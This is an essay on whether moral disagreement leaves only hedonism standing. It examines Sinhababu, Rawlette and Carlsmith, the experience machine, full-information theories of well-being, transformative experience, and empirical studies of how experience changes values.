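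In *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), Neil Sinhababu argues that people should give up all their moral beliefs except the belief that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad, along with whatever follows from it. In *The Feeling of Value* (2016), Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends the related view that goodness is itself a quality people feel.

### Sinhababu's argument

Critics of moral truth have long pointed to moral disagreement. Sinhababu points to it too, but he uses it to discredit hedonism's rivals. He starts with an argument that would leave people with no moral beliefs at all:

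1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread.
3. If error about a subject is widespread, people should keep only the beliefs about it that they formed by reliable processes.
4. If error about morality is widespread, people have no reliable process for forming moral beliefs.
5. Error about morality is widespread (from 1 and 2).
6. So people should keep only the moral beliefs that they formed by reliable processes (from 3 and 5).
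7. But they have no such processes (from 4 and 5).
8. So they should give up all their moral beliefs (from 6 and 7).

Sinhababu then rejects the fourth premise because he thinks it has one exception, "phenomenal introspection", which means attending to one's own experience to find out what it is like. He argues that this is reliable and shows that pleasure is good. It can't show that promises are binding or that knowledge is worth having for its own sake, because it only reveals what experiences are like. He therefore believes that pleasure is good and suspends judgment about every other supposed good.

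This argument for hedonism depends on moral disagreement. If Parfit was right that moral disagreements would mostly disappear under ideal conditions, people would have less reason to distrust their other moral beliefs, and pleasure would lose its special position.

### From disagreement to error

The claim that one side must be mistaken assumes that moral truths are objective. Stevenson thought two people could disagree in attitude without either being wrong, so anyone who agrees with him can reject the first premise. Sinhababu says he is setting such views aside.

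To show how deep disagreement goes, Sinhababu describes a scene near the end of the *Odyssey*. Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks these killings call for revenge, and they form a small part of a happy ending. Sinhababu also cites disagreements about slavery, animals, sex, vengeance and genocide.

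Some of these disagreements might really be about facts. But Sinhababu thinks that people's moral beliefs often shape their factual ones. Men who already believe that women should obey them find it easy to believe that women are less rational, and people who feel entitled to eat meat find it easy to believe that animals hardly suffer. This is plausible in many cases, but it doesn't show how much disagreement would remain if everyone corrected their factual errors. Sinhababu concedes that he has no precise measure of how much disagreement his argument needs.

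Widespread error in people's moral beliefs would discredit ordinary moral intuition but not introspection, because intuition produces most of those beliefs and introspection produces few. Suppose people hold 1,000 moral beliefs, and their disagreements show that at least 400 are false. If intuition produced 950 of the 1,000, at least 350 of those are false, or 37%, even if all 50 of the others are false. If introspection produced only 20, all 20 could be true.

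Sinhababu argues that other people's moral mistakes are a problem for each of us, because we should expect to share the human tendency to make them. Similarly, a woman who has never seen her own appendix believes she has one because other people do. The comparison is imperfect, because she may have evidence that she differs from the people who made the worst moral mistakes. For example, slave owners profited from their beliefs about slavery, and she may have nothing to gain from hers. But most people can find some reason to think they are an exception.

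Sinhababu also doesn't think people can solve the problem by making their beliefs more coherent, since fitting unreliable beliefs together doesn't make them reliable. He gives little weight to the few things most people agree on. Perhaps every culture teaches that adults should support their elderly parents, but that could be because parents have so much control over what children learn about morality.

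### Whether people know their own experience

Sinhababu thinks someone can tell that a pleasure is good by attending to the experience, just as she can tell that the yellow is bright when she looks at a lemon. He admits that he occasionally doubts this. When he does, he eats or drinks something pleasant, considers the experience and becomes convinced again.

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. People could check the telescope against distant objects on Earth, so they had reason to trust it when it showed moons around Jupiter. Introspection likewise gives true beliefs about colours and sounds, so we have reason to trust it about value.

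The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that introspection has such a good record. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), he argues that people make gross errors about their current experience even when they reflect at length in favourable conditions. For example, many people believe they see a wide area clearly, but if they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they cannot identify it until it is nearly in front of them. He also questions whether people can tell if joy has a distinctive feeling common to all its instances.

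Sinhababu replies that people also make visual mistakes about complicated scenes and in bad conditions, yet nobody stops trusting eyesight as a result. He thinks many of Schwitzgebel's examples involve people guessing what they ought to be experiencing instead of attending to what they are experiencing. He also notes that even Schwitzgebel accepts that people can tell when they are in serious pain.

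This seems enough to show that a man with toothache knows he is in pain. It is less clear that he knows whether his pain and his grief share a single quality of badness, and that question is much closer to the one about joy. The comparison with Galileo also has a weakness, because later astronomers could check the moons of Jupiter with other instruments, but nobody has a second way to check what introspection tells us about value.

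Sinhababu's argument also faces an objection from evolution. Natural selection favours moral beliefs that help people reproduce, whether or not they are true. He answers that animals needed to know what they were experiencing in order to learn about their surroundings, so selection made introspection accurate, and the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product. But an animal that pursued whatever felt pleasant would often find food and mates, so selection would have given people a strong tendency to regard pleasure as good even if it had no value.

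### Whether pleasures have something in common

A massage and the news of a friend's promotion are both pleasant, but they don't feel much alike. The philosopher Fred Feldman thinks that pleasures have almost no feeling in common and are united by a person's attitude towards them. Sinhababu replies that a lemon and a sunny sky look very different, yet both are bright. He suggests that anyone who still agrees with Feldman should become a pluralist hedonist, who recognises a different kind of goodness in each basic kind of pleasure. This would save Sinhababu's argument, but hedonists would then have to agree on how much of one kind of pleasure makes up for the loss of another.

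In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), Rawlette offers some scientific evidence for a common quality. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found that grief and loneliness share some of the neural pathways that make physical pain distressing, and opiates relieve both pain and the distress of young animals separated from their mothers. Michel Cabanac and others asked people to rate physical and mental pleasures and displeasures on one scale, and found that people's later choices tended to produce the highest total rating.

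The evidence makes a common quality more plausible but doesn't establish it. A drug can reduce two different feelings, and people can rate restaurants and films out of ten without thinking that a good meal and a good film feel alike. Cabanac's results suggest that people can compare their pleasures, which is useful to a hedonist even if those pleasures have no single feeling in common.

Rawlette's argument also depends on the badness of pain being part of the experience. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out that lying down can make pain easier to bear although the sensations stay the same, which suggests that much of the badness of pain lies in the urge to fight it. Rawlette agrees that pain has at least two parts. Patients on morphine sometimes say that they still feel the sensation but no longer mind it. She thinks they have lost a feeling of badness, not merely a plan to avoid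 the sensation, because newborn babies feel pain without being able to plan.

She also describes the work of Paul Brand, a doctor whose leprosy patients kept injuring themselves because the disease had destroyed the feeling in their hands and feet. Brand made gloves and socks with sensors that warned them of danger, but they ignored the warnings. He then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and they switched it off. This shows that pain motivates people in a way that a mere signal does not. The result fits Rawlette's view, but it also fits the view that pain is unpleasant because people desperately want it to stop.

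### From feeling good to being good

Carlsmith argues in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022) that even if introspection is reliable and all pleasures share one feeling, the most important step, from pleasure feeling good to its being good, is still missing. Carlsmith imagines a nihilist, someone who believes that nothing has value. She agrees that pleasure feels good and that she cannot be wrong about how it feels. But this only describes her experience, and she sees no reason to believe that pleasure is good in the sense that matters here, which is that people have reason to bring it about.

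Suppose first that goodness is a property beyond the natural world. Carlsmith asks what would happen if eating bricks had this property and pleasure did not. Pleasure would feel exactly as it does now, and people would form the same beliefs about it. Introspection can detect the brightness of yellow because brightness is part of the experience. To detect a separate property of goodness, it would need a power that nobody has explained, and people who believe in other goods could claim a similar power for their own intuitions.

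Rawlette avoids this problem because she thinks goodness is part of the natural world. On her view, "intrinsically good" means having the quality that pleasant experiences share. She imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. He describes the colours, sounds and smells, but he can describe two other qualities only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that these qualities are facts about both how the world is and what has value.

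Moore argued that for any natural property, people can sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Gibbard argued similarly that if "pleasant" and "good" meant the same thing, it would be as absurd to say that some pleasant things are not good as to say that some pleasant things are not pleasant. Rawlette replies that "good" has several meanings. In her view, a torturer's pleasure is as good in itself as an equally strong pleasure from nursing an injured bird. But a tendency to enjoy torture is disastrous for everyone else, so people can truthfully say that his pleasure is not good overall. She thinks the only incoherent claim would be that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

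But someone could ignore the consequences of the torturer's pleasure and still think it worthless. This person may be wrong, but he seems to understand the word "good" as well as Rawlette does. Carlsmith objects more generally that anyone who accepts Rawlette's definition will accept hedonism, but they can't learn whether to accept the definition by attending to pleasure. For that they need a philosophical argument, and two people who have had the same pleasant experience can still disagree about it.

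Sinhababu instead treats the claim that goodness is pleasure as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, and supports it with a theory of moral feelings. He thinks that good events are those that hope and delight represent accurately, and that these feelings represent things by resembling them. A woman's sadness for her friend is accurate if the friend is sad too. Hope is pleasant, so it accurately represents pleasure. He leaves the full defence of this theory for another occasion. The theory needs that defence because a father who hopes that his daughter will grow up honest seems to be hoping for her honesty, whatever his hope feels like.

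### Other people's pleasure

People can introspect only their own pleasures, so Sinhababu infers that other people's pleasures are good from their similarity to one's own. If a lemon looks bright to one person, anyone who has exactly the same experience also has a bright experience. Likewise, if one person's pleasure is good, the same pleasure is good in anyone else.

The inference works if introspection shows that pleasure is simply good. It supports a weaker conclusion if introspection shows only that pleasure is good for the person who feels it. A man could then notice that ending his toothache is good for him, and infer that ending his neighbour's would be good for her, without seeing any reason to help her.

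Rawlette gives three reasons to think that a man should care about his neighbour's toothache. First, when people are in pain, it seems to them that anyone who can help ought to. Second, nothing in the feeling of pain picks out a particular person who must act, and a neighbour may be as able to relieve it as the sufferer. Third, she doubts that a person has a lasting self that both acts now and feels the results later. In her view, there are only connections between memories, desires and experiences at different times, and she does not see why these should give the man more reason to prevent his own pain next year than to prevent his neighbour's.

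Her first reason is a report of how pain seems to her, but an egoist may report something else. She also points out that the feeling contains no reference to anyone in particular, but it contains no reference to everyone either. The argument about the self is harder for an ordinary egoist to answer. However, Carlsmith notes that it leaves room for an even narrower egoism, on which a person at each moment should care only about pleasure at that moment. Introspection alone doesn't rule this view out, though few people could live by it.

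Agreeing that pain is bad might not change what people want, either. Sinhababu is an externalist about moral motivation, so on his view Gibbard's Caligula could agree that his victims' pain is bad and keep torturing them.

### Whether the argument undermines itself

Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths are objective, whether introspection is reliable and what pleasure is. If widespread disagreement about a subject makes most ways of forming beliefs about it unreliable, philosophical reasoning seems unreliable too. Sinhababu used that reasoning to support his premises, so people might have to give those up as well.

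Some arguments against moral truth would also force people to give up their beliefs about colours, numbers and what counts as good evidence. Sinhababu says that his own argument does not, because people disagree much less about these subjects than about morality. This reply works for arithmetic, but philosophers disagree a great deal about the foundations of ethics.

He has a better reply for some premises than for others. Everyday practice supports the principle that widespread disagreement should reduce confidence. If 99.9% of botanists agree about a plant, other people should believe them, but if botanists are divided, other people should suspend judgment. Most investors should also have no opinion about which shares will beat the market. His argument also needs the claims that moral truths are objective and that pleasure has moral value, and neither has such support.

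People even disagree about whether pleasure is always good in itself. Someone brought up to feel guilty about sex may think that sexual pleasure is bad. Sinhababu attributes this judgment to guilt and disgust, and thinks that introspection alone always shows pleasure to be good. But a defender of moral intuition could likewise blame its mistakes on fear and self-interest. Sinhababu would have to answer that introspection has proved reliable on subjects other than morality, such as colours and sounds. His argument therefore depends largely on whether that success is a good reason to trust introspection about value.

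### The experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A customer would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and could spend her life believing that she was writing a great novel or making friends. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers have concluded that people value more than how their lives feel.

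Rawlette replies that a hedonist also has good reasons to stay out of the machine. A person inside it can't help anyone else or protect herself if the machine breaks or its owner turns cruel. If we imagine a perfect machine that removes these problems and manages everyone's welfare better than they could, people outside it have nothing useful left to do, and Rawlette thinks going in no longer seems so crazy.

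Carlsmith's version is harder to explain this way. Phoebe is a physicist who loves her family and has signed a notarised statement refusing to enter any such machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her, puts her in one and leaves an unconscious android in her place. Her family never notices, and she has more pleasure than before. Another neighbour, Wendell, thinks Allan's act was terrible because Phoebe had refused, and his objection does not depend on how anyone feels.

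Sinhababu would deny that Wendell's intuition is good evidence, since it comes from the same unreliable source as the intuitions of people who approved of slavery. He accepts that hedonism will keep feeling wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion looks the same to someone who knows how it works. If so, people could have an excellent argument for hedonism and still not agree on it.

Other philosophers have tested whether people refuse the machine because they value reality or because of status quo bias, a preference for things to stay as they are. Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to return when told nothing about those lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security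 prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

If nearly everyone strongly preferred reality, far more than half of the students should have returned to it in the version without any information. But besides changing the status quo, the scenario means that a student who leaves the machine loses everyone she thinks of as her friends and family, so she might stay because she is attached to them. Basil Smith, another critic of these surveys, raised this problem and also questioned whether a sample of only students was representative.

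Weijers (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also argues that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. In his surveys, three successive changes to Nozick's scenario raised the share of people choosing the machine by a total of 40 percentage points. Removing distractions, such as worries about whether the machine would work, added 16 points. Asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12. Another 12 came from saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither choice would preserve the status quo.

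These results weaken the case that people refuse the machine mainly because they value reality, but they don't show that people value only pleasure. Half of the students who imagined that their real life was one of luxury in Monaco turned it down, and some who imagined that theirs was in prison still chose to return to it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that aversion to risk may influence these choices and that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But that meaning may come partly from dealing with other real people, whom someone in Nozick's machine would never meet.

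The surveys also measure what people choose, which may differ from what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses the objection that philosophers' trained judgments should count for more than ordinary participants' judgments. A hedonist could reply that both groups are biased. If so, responses to the experience machine are weak evidence against hedonism, and they would be weak evidence for it even if everyone surveyed chose the machine.

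### Pleasures that nobody can have yet

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how hedonism might lead people to converge without anyone trying to do good. Suppose the best world is the one with the most well-being, goodness is a quality of experience, and people who have a good experience tend to recognise that it is good. People who wanted only the best for themselves might then try many experiences, discover the same good ones, and end up living much as an impartial hedonist would want. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in these assumptions but don't think anyone should be confident in them.

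Even if the assumptions are true, people can recognise only the experiences they can have. The best experiences may be so alien that no present person could have them, just as a bat could not find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. People might be able to create beings who could enjoy these experiences, but self-interest would give them little reason to do so.

Everyone alive could therefore agree that toothache is bad and a hot bath is good, and still have no direct evidence about the experiences that matter most.

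## Whether people can judge experiences they have not had

People have never had most of one another's experiences, so the question arises even without imagining alien pleasures. A nun who entered an enclosed convent at eighteen has never won a race, and a champion rower may never have spent a whole day in silence. If they disagree about what makes a life good, each is judging a kind of life she hasn't lived.

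### The burdens of judgment

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls tried to explain how people can reason carefully about what is good and still disagree, even if none of them is stupid, selfish or dishonest. He called the causes of such disagreement "the burdens of judgment". As *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* explains, they allow someone to see people who reject her deepest moral commitments as reasonable. Althorpe (2019), in *The Burden of Total Experience and Epistemic Abstinence*, lists six of them:

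- The evidence is complex, and some of it conflicts.
- People give different weights to the same considerations.
- Concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them in hard cases.
- People's whole experience of life shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values.
- There are often strong moral considerations on both sides.
- No society has room for every value, so people have to choose between them.

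The fourth burden is that people have different experiences. Rawls thought that people in a modern society, with its many occupations and ethnic groups, lead such different lives that they will disagree at least a little about most complicated questions.

Althorpe contrasts two disagreements to show what this burden adds. Two meteorologists disagree about whether it will rain on Sunday because the weather data are messy. Their childhoods have nothing to do with it, and more data would help. Two citizens disagree about whether reducing poverty or protecting the environment should come first, even though they accept the same statistics and agree about what makes each problem serious. One grew up poor in public housing, and the other spent her childhood weekends camping and hiking.

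Althorpe thinks this burden underlies several of the others, because people's experience also affects how they interpret vague concepts and weigh opposing considerations. He adds that people often cannot communicate their experience. The woman who grew up poor can describe a winter without heating, but she could not list all of the thousands of small events that shaped her view. Even if she could, her neighbour would not have the same emotional response to the list.

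Some people seem to escape their upbringing, such as those who leave the religious cults they grew up in. Althorpe replies that a former member may become a committed atheist because of what the cult did to him. He also mentions Benjamin Lay, who had seen atrocities against slaves in Barbados and condemned slavery in the eighteenth century, when most people around him accepted it. These replies make the claim that experience shapes people's values very hard to refute, since almost any view will fit something in a person's past. But Lay's case also shows that experience can give people knowledge as well as change how they weigh values, because he knew things about slavery that his neighbours could ignore. It is less clear that a childhood spent hiking teaches anyone whether protecting nature matters more than reducing poverty.

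Rawls drew political conclusions from the burdens of judgment, but he did not think they should make people doubt their own beliefs. A Catholic can accept that an atheist is reasonable and has simply lived a different life, and still think that Catholicism is true. Whether the two would agree if they could share their experiences is a separate question.

### Asking people who have tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge between them. He held that if all or almost all of them prefer one, and not out of a sense of duty, it is the more desirable pleasure. If these "competent judges" disagree, the majority decides.

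Mill, a hedonist, used the test to rank pleasures. Sobel (2009) writes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the test inspired later philosophers to drop the assumption that pleasure is what makes an option good. In their version, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, apart from moral considerations, that option is better for her, whatever else is true of it.

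Suppose Nina is twenty and can either enter a contemplative convent or train as a competitive rower. Mill would have her consult women who have done both. There are very few of them, and they are not typical. A rower who entered a convent was probably either tired of rowing or strongly drawn to prayer, and a nun who left her convent to row was probably unhappy there. Most of these women will recommend the life they switched to, so a majority vote would largely measure how many had moved in each direction.

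Mill considered a related objection, that some people who have known the pleasures of the intellect later prefer idleness and sensual pleasure. He answered that the capacity for nobler feelings, like a tender plant, dies easily if neglected, and that these people could no longer enjoy the higher pleasures by the time they chose the lower ones. He may be right about some of them, but a man who loves parties could equally say that years of study had ruined a philosopher's capacity to enjoy parties. To decide which of them is a competent judge, we need to know which change was a loss.

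### What a fully informed person would want

Later philosophers replaced Mill's panel of judges with a better-informed version of the person. On a full-information account, a person's good is what she would want for herself if she knew, and had vividly experienced, everything relevant. Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course he could take. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that people should test their desires by repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts, and that only the desires that survive are rational.

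Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how such accounts became so demanding. The simplest view is that something is good for a man if he wants it. This fails if he wants to take a drug and doesn't know that it will harm him years later, so we should ask what he would want if he did know. He must also know about the alternatives, be able to understand what he learns, and reason well about how to get what he wants. Even that is not enough to choose between two films, because he needs to know how each would affect him, and he could know that only if he had watched both. For the same reason, he would need to have experienced all the lives available to him to choose between them.

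However, someone who knows everything has different needs from someone who does not. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post that compares these accounts with Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating people's wishes, gives the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. She would benefit from looking up when the film starts, but her fully informed self already knows and would not bother. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. He held that a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want in her actual circumstances.

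Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, notes that such theories are attractive partly because they connect a person's good with something in herself, which helps explain why she should care about it. They also seem to offer a way around Rawls's burden of total experience. If the nun and the rower each had a fully informed adviser, each adviser would have lived both as a nun and as a rower. The advisers might still differ in temperament, but neither could tell the other that she would change her mind if she tried the other life.

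David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things valuable should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We put a new battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right and there would be nothing to improve. Sobel replies that information gives a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. When researchers want to know which ice cream someone likes best, they have him cleanse his palate between flavours and vary the order in which he tastes them, so that other tastes don't distort his judgment. They can do this without knowing in advance which flavour he ought to prefer. This seems a good answer to Enoch, but Nina's adviser would have to keep each whole life she experienced from distorting her judgment of the others.

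### Living as a nun and as a rower

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the adviser could not do so, and that the whole approach is unworkable. Rosati (1995) reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Both asked how the adviser could get the knowledge she needs.

Sobel thinks a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, so reading every book about convents and rowing might not be enough for Nina's adviser. He also thinks living one life can bias how a person experiences another. For a nun who entered at eighteen, never having heard a crowd cheer for her is part of what her life is like. Being a champion may involve caring so much about a tenth of a second that losing it ruins a month, and someone with the nun's detachment would not know how that feels.

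Suppose the adviser lives the two lives one after the other and remembers them both. If she rows first, convent life may seem slow to her, and if she starts as a nun, racing may seem trivial. If, to use invented numbers, the first life seems worth 8 out of 10 to her and the second seems worth 5, she recommends whichever she lived first. Her advice then depends on the order, even though she has lived the same two lives either way. Ten possible lives can be lived in 3,628,800 orders, and the account gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

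Sobel therefore considered an adviser who forgets each life before she begins the next. She comes to each life fresh, but she must get her memories back at the end to compare them. She then remembers that a night of prayer seemed to bring her close to God, and that a final seemed like the most important event in the world. But now that she remembers both, neither may still seem that way to her. Sobel argues that suddenly recalling a life from such a different point of view may be very unlike living it, so the adviser may be unable to judge what she recalls.

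He raised three further difficulties. The process might drive the adviser insane. If she stayed sane, she might become so used to her own perfection that she would think her ordinary self better off dead, much as someone with a brain injury might despise her life because she remembers how clever she used to be. Her views might also change over time, so that her advice in one year conflicts with her advice in another. Nina would then need a reason to follow one year's advice over the other's.

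Rosati's objection concerns the adviser's personality. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains it by contrasting the choice between lives with the choice between ice creams. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach will have the same tastes afterwards. But if a woman chooses whether to spend her life caring about how other people feel or to remain stubbornly insensitive to them, her choice will develop or stifle some of her sensibilities. To appreciate either life fully, she has to be a certain sort of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either life.

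Rosati also doubted that people would have reason to listen to such an adviser. Suppose a man lacks empathy and freely points out his friends' faults. His adviser must feel empathy to understand how much this hurts them. If the adviser then wants him to be kinder, the man may not care, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of him would love it.

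### Replies to Sobel and Rosati

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that imagining her adviser leads to difficult problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. He suggests that full information could mean everything the person herself is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also gives up the perfect adviser. He defends the view that a person's welfare depends on the preferences she can form with accurate information and careful judgment. He thinks the amount of information she needs may vary from choice to choice. On this view, Nina should visit the convent and talk to rowers, but she doesn't have to live both lives.

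In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate, Gwern argues against the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. People make mistakes when they compare holidays or restaurants, but they still learn something from the comparison. He describes a proposal in which the adviser compares lives two at a time and gives points to the winners, so a few close comparisons do not spoil the whole ranking. A reader of the outline replied that some lives may not have a definite ranking, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. If half of Nina's possible advisers recommend rowing and half recommend the convent, perhaps neither life is better for her.

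Gwern also reports that the philosopher Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to take up the point of view of each life. Tupa thinks that knowing what something is like is different from judging how good it is. Yudkowsky gives an example that supports him in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want this prediction to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather judge possible experiences by his present values, including concern for his future self. This is a good reason to deny that people are always the best judges of the lives they are living. But Nina's present values come from her own twenty years, so relying on them brings back the burden of total experience. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's similar point that the limits removed by full-information accounts help make people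 able to value things as they do.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament of Ninas with different histories, who vote and bargain over what she should do. None of them has to forget anything, and the vote combines their different voices. But as the post acknowledges, no member will have lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the ones she hasn't lived. Members who became nuns and members who became rowers would then disagree for the same reason the real nun and rower do.

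In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati's worry about the man without empathy. He argues that people's ideals for themselves are part of what motivates them. If the man already wishes he were kinder, he has a reason to listen to a kinder version of himself. If he has no such wish, Rosati's objection still stands.

These replies make full-information accounts more plausible as theories of what is good for a particular person, but they do less to show that different people would agree. If each person needs only the information she can take in, the nun and the rower will again have different information. If some lives have no definite ranking, a fully informed nun and a fully informed rower could each keep the life they have without being mistaken. Shemmer imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require.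 The adviser wants the actual man to convert too, but the man could reasonably refuse. Other advisers with the same information might not have converted.

### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that Nina would have a problem even if she had never heard of ideal advisers. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) illustrates the problem with Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite does not know what it is like, so he may not know how much he would value eating it. To use standard decision theory, he would have to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and he cannot do that without knowing the values.

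Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if people cannot know what it is like until they have it, and "personally transformative" if it changes what they care about. Eating Vegemite is unlikely to be personally transformative, but becoming a parent or entering a convent may be transformative in both ways.

One reply is that Nina can treat her ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose that, after talking to many nuns, she thinks there is a 70% chance that convent life would be worth 8 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth 1. Convent life then has an expected value of 5.9, so she should choose it over a rowing career that she values at 5. She only needs to know how convent life tends to turn out for people like her, not what it is like.

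This seems to deal with Vegemite, but it works less well if the convent would change what Nina wants. She may now rate a life without ambition at 2, but expect that she would rate it at 8 if she became a nun. She can't learn which rating to use by talking to more nuns. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. That may help someone who is curious about only one option, but Nina might be equally curious about both.

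Paul's account also makes some disagreements hard to interpret. A woman who cared mainly about her career may find, after her daughter is born, that nothing matters to her as much as the child. She might have discovered a good that her childless friends cannot see, or she might just have acquired a very strong desire, and the two would probably feel the same to her.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes a more gradual kind of change, in which people work towards values they do not yet fully have. According to *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), Callard thinks such people act on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". For example, someone may try to learn to appreciate fine cooking before he can taste what is good about it. Nina might spend weekends at the convent and find the services dull, but suspect that this is her own failing and keep going back to learn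 to love what the nuns love. Callard considers this process rational, even though Nina can't yet fully explain her reasons.

This helps explain how people can reason their way towards unfamiliar values, but it does not imply that they will arrive at the same ones. While Nina learns to love silence, her friend may be learning to love competition, and each will see more in her own life than the other can. A boy who joins a violent gang because he senses something fine in its loyalty is also acting on a partial grasp of what he takes to be good. He and Nina could each call the other mistaken.

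A hedonist might reply that aspiration never changes anyone's ultimate values. Ammann discusses this objection with the example of Garry, who sets out to value poetry and succeeds. On this view, Garry always valued pleasure and has only found a new way to get it. If so, experience has changed only his instrumental values, and people with very different experiences could still share an ultimate good. One test is whether Garry would give up poetry for a pill that he was sure would give him slightly more of the same pleasure. If he would refuse, he seems to value poetry for its own sake.

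Ammann argues that people's early values can develop in several directions. A child who hates all violence may become a pacifist or come to support a powerful state that can keep the peace, and the child's experiences may determine which. But the pacifist and the supporter of a powerful state might still agree that violence is bad and disagree only about how to prevent it, so this kind of change doesn't have to affect ultimate values.

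### Evidence that experience changes values

When people's values change after an experience, they may have learned something, developed different tastes, or adapted to circumstances they have to live with. Researchers can seldom fully separate these explanations. People who choose an experience also usually differ from those who don't, which is the same difficulty Nina faces when she consults former rowers.

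In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), the economists David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer studied Pakistanis who had applied to go on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. More Pakistanis apply than can get visas, so the government holds a lottery. The economists surveyed about 1,600 applicants for the 2006 pilgrimage several months after the winners returned, and compared the winners with the losers. Since luck decided who went, later differences between the two groups were probably due to the pilgrimage.

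The pilgrims were about a quarter more likely than the others to pray regularly in a mosque, and nearly twice as likely to fast when their religion did not require it. They relied less on local customs such as wearing amulets. They were also more likely to accept education and jobs for women, and about a fifth more likely to say that people of different religions are equal. The economists attributed these changes mainly to contact with Muslims from around the world.

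Much of this looks like new evidence. A man who believed that Muslims from other sects were hostile, or that respectable women never work, could learn otherwise by meeting them. The increase in prayer is harder to classify, because a pilgrim might have learned more about his faith or come to enjoy prayer more. People may also exaggerate their piety in a survey, particularly if they have just been on a pilgrimage. The study gives little evidence about ultimate values, since everyone in it was already committed enough to Islam to apply to go.

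Psychedelic drugs can change beliefs within a day. Sandeep Nayak and Roland Griffiths (2022) surveyed 1,606 people who said a psychedelic experience had changed one of their beliefs. The proportion who thought insects are conscious rose from 33% before the experience to 57% after it. For plants it rose from 26% to 61%, and for man-made objects from 3% to 15%. But these people had to remember what they used to believe, and the survey only included people who reported a changed belief. Nayak and other colleagues (2023) questioned people before and after they took psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. The researchers found only small increases in how much mind people attributed to things like plants and rocks, and little or no change in other beliefs about the nature of reality.

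A belief that plants are conscious could change what someone thinks is good, because it greatly increases the number of beings whose experiences might matter. In a more direct study of values, Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris (2018) gave psilocybin to seven patients with severe depression. A week later, the patients felt more connected to nature and held less authoritarian political views. Seven people are too few to conclude much from, and feeling less depressed may have changed how they answered.

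Of the three explanations, a changed taste or outlook best fits the psychedelic results. A person who takes psilocybin may become more inclined to believe that plants are conscious without having examined any. She may have learned something about her own mind, such as that she can feel awe without believing in God. But if the drug makes everything seem conscious, including man-made objects, her new belief is poor evidence that plants are.

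Studies of disability often find that people who live with a condition judge it very differently from people who only imagine it. Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues (1994) compared survivors of serious spinal cord injuries with emergency care staff. Among the survivors, 92% said they were glad to be alive, but only 18% of the staff thought they would be after such an injury. Similarly, 86% of the survivors rated their quality of life as average or better, whereas 17% of the staff expected theirs would be.

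Some of this gap exists because the survivors know things the staff do not. A nurse who imagines paralysis may think only about being unable to walk and forget that she would still have friends, books and arguments about politics. But the survivors may also have adapted by lowering their expectations or caring less about what they can no longer do. Adaptation is often incomplete. Richard Lucas (2007) used two long-running national surveys to follow people from several years before they became disabled to several years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered very little. People can therefore be right that disability makes life worse on average and still greatly exaggerate how bad it would be.

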